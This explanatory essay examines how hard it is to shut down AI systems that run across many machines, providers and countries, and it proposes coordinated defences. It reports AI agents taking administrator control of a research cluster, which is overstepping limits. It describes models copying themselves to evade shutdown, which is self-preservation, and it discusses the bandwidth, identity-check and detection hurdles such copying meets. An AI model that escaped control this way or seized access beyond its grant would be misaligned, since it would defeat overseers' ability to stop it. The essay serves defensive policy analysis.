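Until there is such a limit, the months by which open models trail closed ones are mainly useful for fixing whatever the next open model will be able to attack. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, but browser makers can protect users against every copy of it by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

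## Systems spread across many machines and countries

The fifth premise of the unplugging argument can fail even if nobody has published a model's weights, because the system may still be running elsewhere after someone stops it in one place. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centers. That alone doesn't make them hard to stop, because the number of machines matters less than whether anyone knows where they all are and can reach them.

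| Arrangement | Who could stop it | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| One model in many data centers under one owner | The owner | Which sites are running it, which its own records should show |
| A model split among volunteers' computers | The coordinator, if there is one, or enough of the volunteers | Who holds each part |
| An agent system rented from several providers | The operator, or each provider for its own part | Which accounts belong to the same system |
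| A system that copies itself without permission | The owner of each machine it has reached | Which machines those are |

### Many data centers, one owner

The Commerce Department's June order to cut off foreign nationals reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company had disabled both models for all customers by the next day. Anthropic was renting computers from at least four companies at the time, but the number of buildings involved does not seem to have hindered the shutdown.

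Spreading a model over many sites protects the service from a fire or a power failure, but its owner can still decide to shut it down. The owner's weakness is the software that controls all those machines. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. If agents did that to an owner's whole network, the owner might have to phone each site and have staff switch off the servers by hand. It would need a list of sites and phone numbers stored outside that network.

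### Volunteers and rented parts

A computation that depends on a coordinator can be shut off by that coordinator, however many computers it uses. From 1999 to 2020, SETI@home, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, used volunteers' home computers to search radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life. The project's servers sent each volunteer a small piece of the data and collected the results. In March 2020 the organizers stopped sending out data, and the search ended without anyone touching the volunteers' machines.

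Volunteers can also run a language model together. Petals, a system that researchers released in 2022, lets each volunteer hold a few of a model's layers and passes every request from one computer to the next. No one can stop such a network with one command if it has no coordinator. But the model cannot answer if all the volunteers holding one of its parts disconnect, so someone who could identify the holders of the rarest part would need to persuade only them to leave. Others could replace them if they had the missing weights. Because volunteers know they are taking part, a public warning might lead many of them to quit.

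An agent system that runs on services rented from several providers may have no participants willing to help shut it down. Suppose a criminal group rents a model from one company, servers from another and email accounts from a third. Each company can shut off the service it provides. The company hosting the model has the most power to stop the agent, which cannot decide anything without a model, but the group could switch to another model.

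None of the three companies can see the whole system. Somebody has to work out that the accounts belong together, perhaps from payment records, and get the companies to act at about the same time. If they act one by one over a week, the group has time to replace each part it loses.

### A system that copies itself without permission

If a system copied itself onto other people's machines, nobody would have a complete list of its locations. Some models have copied themselves to other machines in controlled tests, but no case outside such tests is publicly known, judging by The Guardian's *‘No one has done this in the wild’* (2026) and Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), which Anthropic published in October. Zhou and Freeman warn that a small model spreading among household devices would be hard to shut down because it would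 have no central point. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, replied that Anthropic had engineered its experiment to succeed and was confusing speculation with demonstrated abilities.

Size is the main limit on the spread of the most capable models. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters and that models this large have to run in data centers, where their developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down. If such a model needed as much storage per parameter as Kimi K3, its weights would take up about 2.8 terabytes. Sending them would take more than six hours at one gigabit per second and about two and a half days at 100 megabits per second. A company that monitored its outgoing traffic would have a fair chance of noticing the transfer.

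Each copy of a large model would need a server full of expensive chips. There are far fewer of these servers than ordinary computers, and their owners usually keep them busy and would notice the lost capacity. A small model avoids this problem, but it is less capable, so it is more likely to make mistakes that stop it from spreading.

A system that rented its computers would need money and an identity that a cloud provider would accept. An early evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute found that models, the best of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably. Models have improved a great deal, so this result is weak evidence of what they can do now, but providers could make unauthorized copying harder at both of these points.

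A system that stole its computing power would not have to pay for it but would have to avoid detection. Owners may notice slow machines, unusual traffic or higher bills, and faster copying would produce more of these signs.

According to Nolan, Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double every few days. Suppose it doubles every three days, and defenders remove a share *r* of the copies at the end of each three-day period. The number of copies is multiplied by 2(1 − *r*) in each period, so it falls only if *r* is more than one half. Starting from 1,000 copies, removing 40 percent each time leaves about 6,200 after 30 days, while removing 60 percent leaves about 110. Defenders can therefore make progress without finding every copy at once, as long as they keep finding most of them. This calculation ignores the possibility that the last copies are the best hidden. Securing devices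 that the system hasn't reached yet would lengthen the doubling time and reduce the share that defenders have to remove.

### Three last resorts

Removing copies one at a time might be too slow if a system had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three extreme measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer assumes an AI that endangers human well-being on a large scale and the continuity of the US government, and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centers.

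The most destructive measure is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would detonate nuclear warheads in space, and the pulses would cause voltage surges in wires on the ground that can damage connected electronics. One detonation would strongly affect roughly 100,000 square kilometers, about the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

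Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear detonations could cripple power grids and communications, but Vermeer doubts that they would reliably destroy the computers. A windowless building with metal siding weakens a pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. Nobody can find out how well the pulses would work without setting one off. A pulse might damage power lines more than chips, leaving people without systems they need to fight the AI, while the AI might recover from backups. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that if officials know where an AI is running, they would probably do better to cut the power there.

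A global internet shutdown would aim to keep the AI's copies from spreading further and coordinating with each other. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt one:

- **Routing.** Governments could disrupt the system by which networks tell each other where to send traffic. This would require control of most of the large companies that carry the world's traffic, many of them outside the United States.
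- **Domain names.** They could disable the directory that translates names of websites into numeric addresses. Only 12 organizations run its central servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would work for about a day, and an AI could use the numeric addresses directly.
- **Physical connections.** They could disconnect undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disconnecting the busiest would disrupt most traffic, but private cables and satellites would still carry some.

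Any of these would do serious harm, because banks, emergency services, armed forces and the control systems of factories and utilities depend on the internet. In *Transcendence*, the virus that takes down the world's networks also destroys the AI. A real internet shutdown would leave every copy of the AI intact on its own computer, and people would have to organize the search for those copies without the internet.

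Vermeer's third measure is to use specialized AI tools against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete its copies. In principle, such tools could follow the rogue AI anywhere and do much less damage than the other measures. Their operators could also give them whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to rely on machines it had broken into.

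Vermeer considers these tools relatively more likely to work, but they are still speculative. The restrictions needed to keep a tool under human control may leave it too weak to beat an unrestricted AI, but without them the tool could become a second rogue AI. He suggests building a kill switch into digital vermin but treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

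Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary, and it concerns an AI that can function without human maintainers and is far more dangerous than any in the incidents of 2026. It is therefore weak evidence about how hard it would be to stop a few hundred copies of a hacking agent. But his advice is useful in both cases. He thinks governments would have to rely on quick local and national measures, and would need to coordinate them with their partners before a crisis.

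### When one country orders a shutdown

Suppose a German company uses an open-weight model to run an agent on rented servers in Frankfurt, Virginia and Tokyo. The agent starts hacking into banks, and German authorities order the company to shut it down.

If the company obeys, it can stop the instances in all three places. If it refuses or has lost control, the authorities can have the servers in Frankfurt switched off, but they cannot send police into a building in Virginia or Tokyo. The instances there keep running, and if the company designed the service to survive the loss of a site, they take over Frankfurt's work. German banks are hardly safer, since the agent can attack them from anywhere.

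Germany could then turn to the cloud providers. If one American company owns the servers in all three places, a single request might be enough, because standard contracts such as AWS's allow a provider to drop a customer at a government's request. Three separate providers would each have their own lawyers and want their own proof. Germany could also ask the American and Japanese governments to use their courts, but they would first have to decide whether they trusted its evidence, and by then the agent might be running in a fourth country.

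The United States had no such difficulty in June, because Anthropic is an American company and controlled the models itself. The American order affected people in countries that had no say in it. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among them, and reports that French and German intelligence agencies have turned to European companies.

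A government that can order a model shut down worldwide may weaken that power by using it. Foreign customers who switch to other suppliers protect themselves from the next order, and the next emergency may involve a system that the US government cannot reach. If the US government agreed with allies in advance on when to use such an order, and gave them some warning, they would have less reason to switch.

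### What advance agreements could change

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that countries facing a globally entrenched system will have to either coordinate or violate each other's sovereignty. It proposes negotiating protocols in advance for simultaneous shutdowns in several countries. In the German example, acting in all three places within the same hour would give the agent much less time to move.

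The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, to which Germany, Japan and the United States belong, is a modest precedent. It requires each member to keep a contact point available day and night, mainly to preserve evidence and help locate suspects. A new agreement could also give these contact points the job of shutting down systems, and specify what evidence a country has to send with a request. It could limit the first shutdown to, for instance, 48 hours, so that a government could agree before it was certain and reverse a mistake with little harm done.

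Even with such an agreement, officials would have to work out who or what was behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US officials who had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One lesson was that shaping an international response depends on this attribution. If Japan suspected that the agent was really a German intelligence operation, it would have good reason to ask questions before helping.

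Countries would also have to confirm that the others had carried out their part. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a joint halt to AI development would work only if each party could verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic added that the verification arrangements behind nuclear arms treaties took decades to build. Countries should find it much easier to agree to shut down one agent than to halt AI development, because a country that cooperates gives up little and may itself be one of the agent's victims. The difficulty returns if a government wants to keep the agent running, perhaps because the agent is attacking a rival.

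The restart may be the hardest part to coordinate. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI from neutralizing it, and warns that if officials lift the restrictions while copies survive, the danger returns to about its earlier level. If Tokyo reconnected its servers while a copy remained in Virginia, the agent could spread back to all three places. An agreement would therefore need a common test for when restarting is safe, and businesses in every country would press their own government to restart first.

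### Impossible, or slower and partial

In May 2026, the director of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, said the world was quickly nearing a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" (Landymore, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). If shutting down an AI means deleting every copy, this is probably right about one that has spread widely without permission. Its owner wouldn't know where the copies were, and no government has authority over all the places they might be.

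Most distributed systems can be shut down. A company can stop its own model in dozens of data centers, and a volunteer project can stop handing out work. An agent system rented from several providers takes longer to stop because the providers must cooperate. Gruetzemacher expects incidents to jump from a single data center to a great many, with little in between, but a system rented from three providers would fall in that gap, and governments could plan for it.

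Spreading systems across many machines can even make them easier to stop. Gruetzemacher separates AIs that work against human control from accidents in which several systems set each other off too fast for people to intervene. Disconnecting the systems from each other can be enough to stop such an accident, much as a stock exchange halts trading during a crash. Nobody has to find and delete every copy, because the copies are harmless once separated.

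The best historical comparison for a self-copying system is Conficker, a computer worm without AI that infected millions of machines starting in late 2008. Infected machines checked long lists of internet addresses for instructions, and in 2009 a coalition of companies and domain registries in about 100 countries blocked most of those addresses. The coalition never removed every copy, but it made the remaining copies much less useful to the criminals who controlled them.

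A self-copying AI would be harder to disarm in this way, because each copy that could run a model could decide for itself what to do next. Defenders could still make it much less dangerous. Searching the data centers and large cloud accounts that can run the biggest models would leave only small copies on weak machines, and banks and hospitals could fix the security flaws those copies relied on. This is consistent with Vermeer's study, in which he rejects sudden worldwide measures by one country and favors coordinated local ones.

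That is slower and less complete than "switching it off" suggests, and how much it helps depends on what the surviving copies can do. Copies that send spam would be a nuisance, but even a few that could help someone build a biological weapon would remain a serious danger. Defenders would also have to keep working for as long as any copies survived, and researchers were still finding machines infected with Conficker more than ten years after it appeared.
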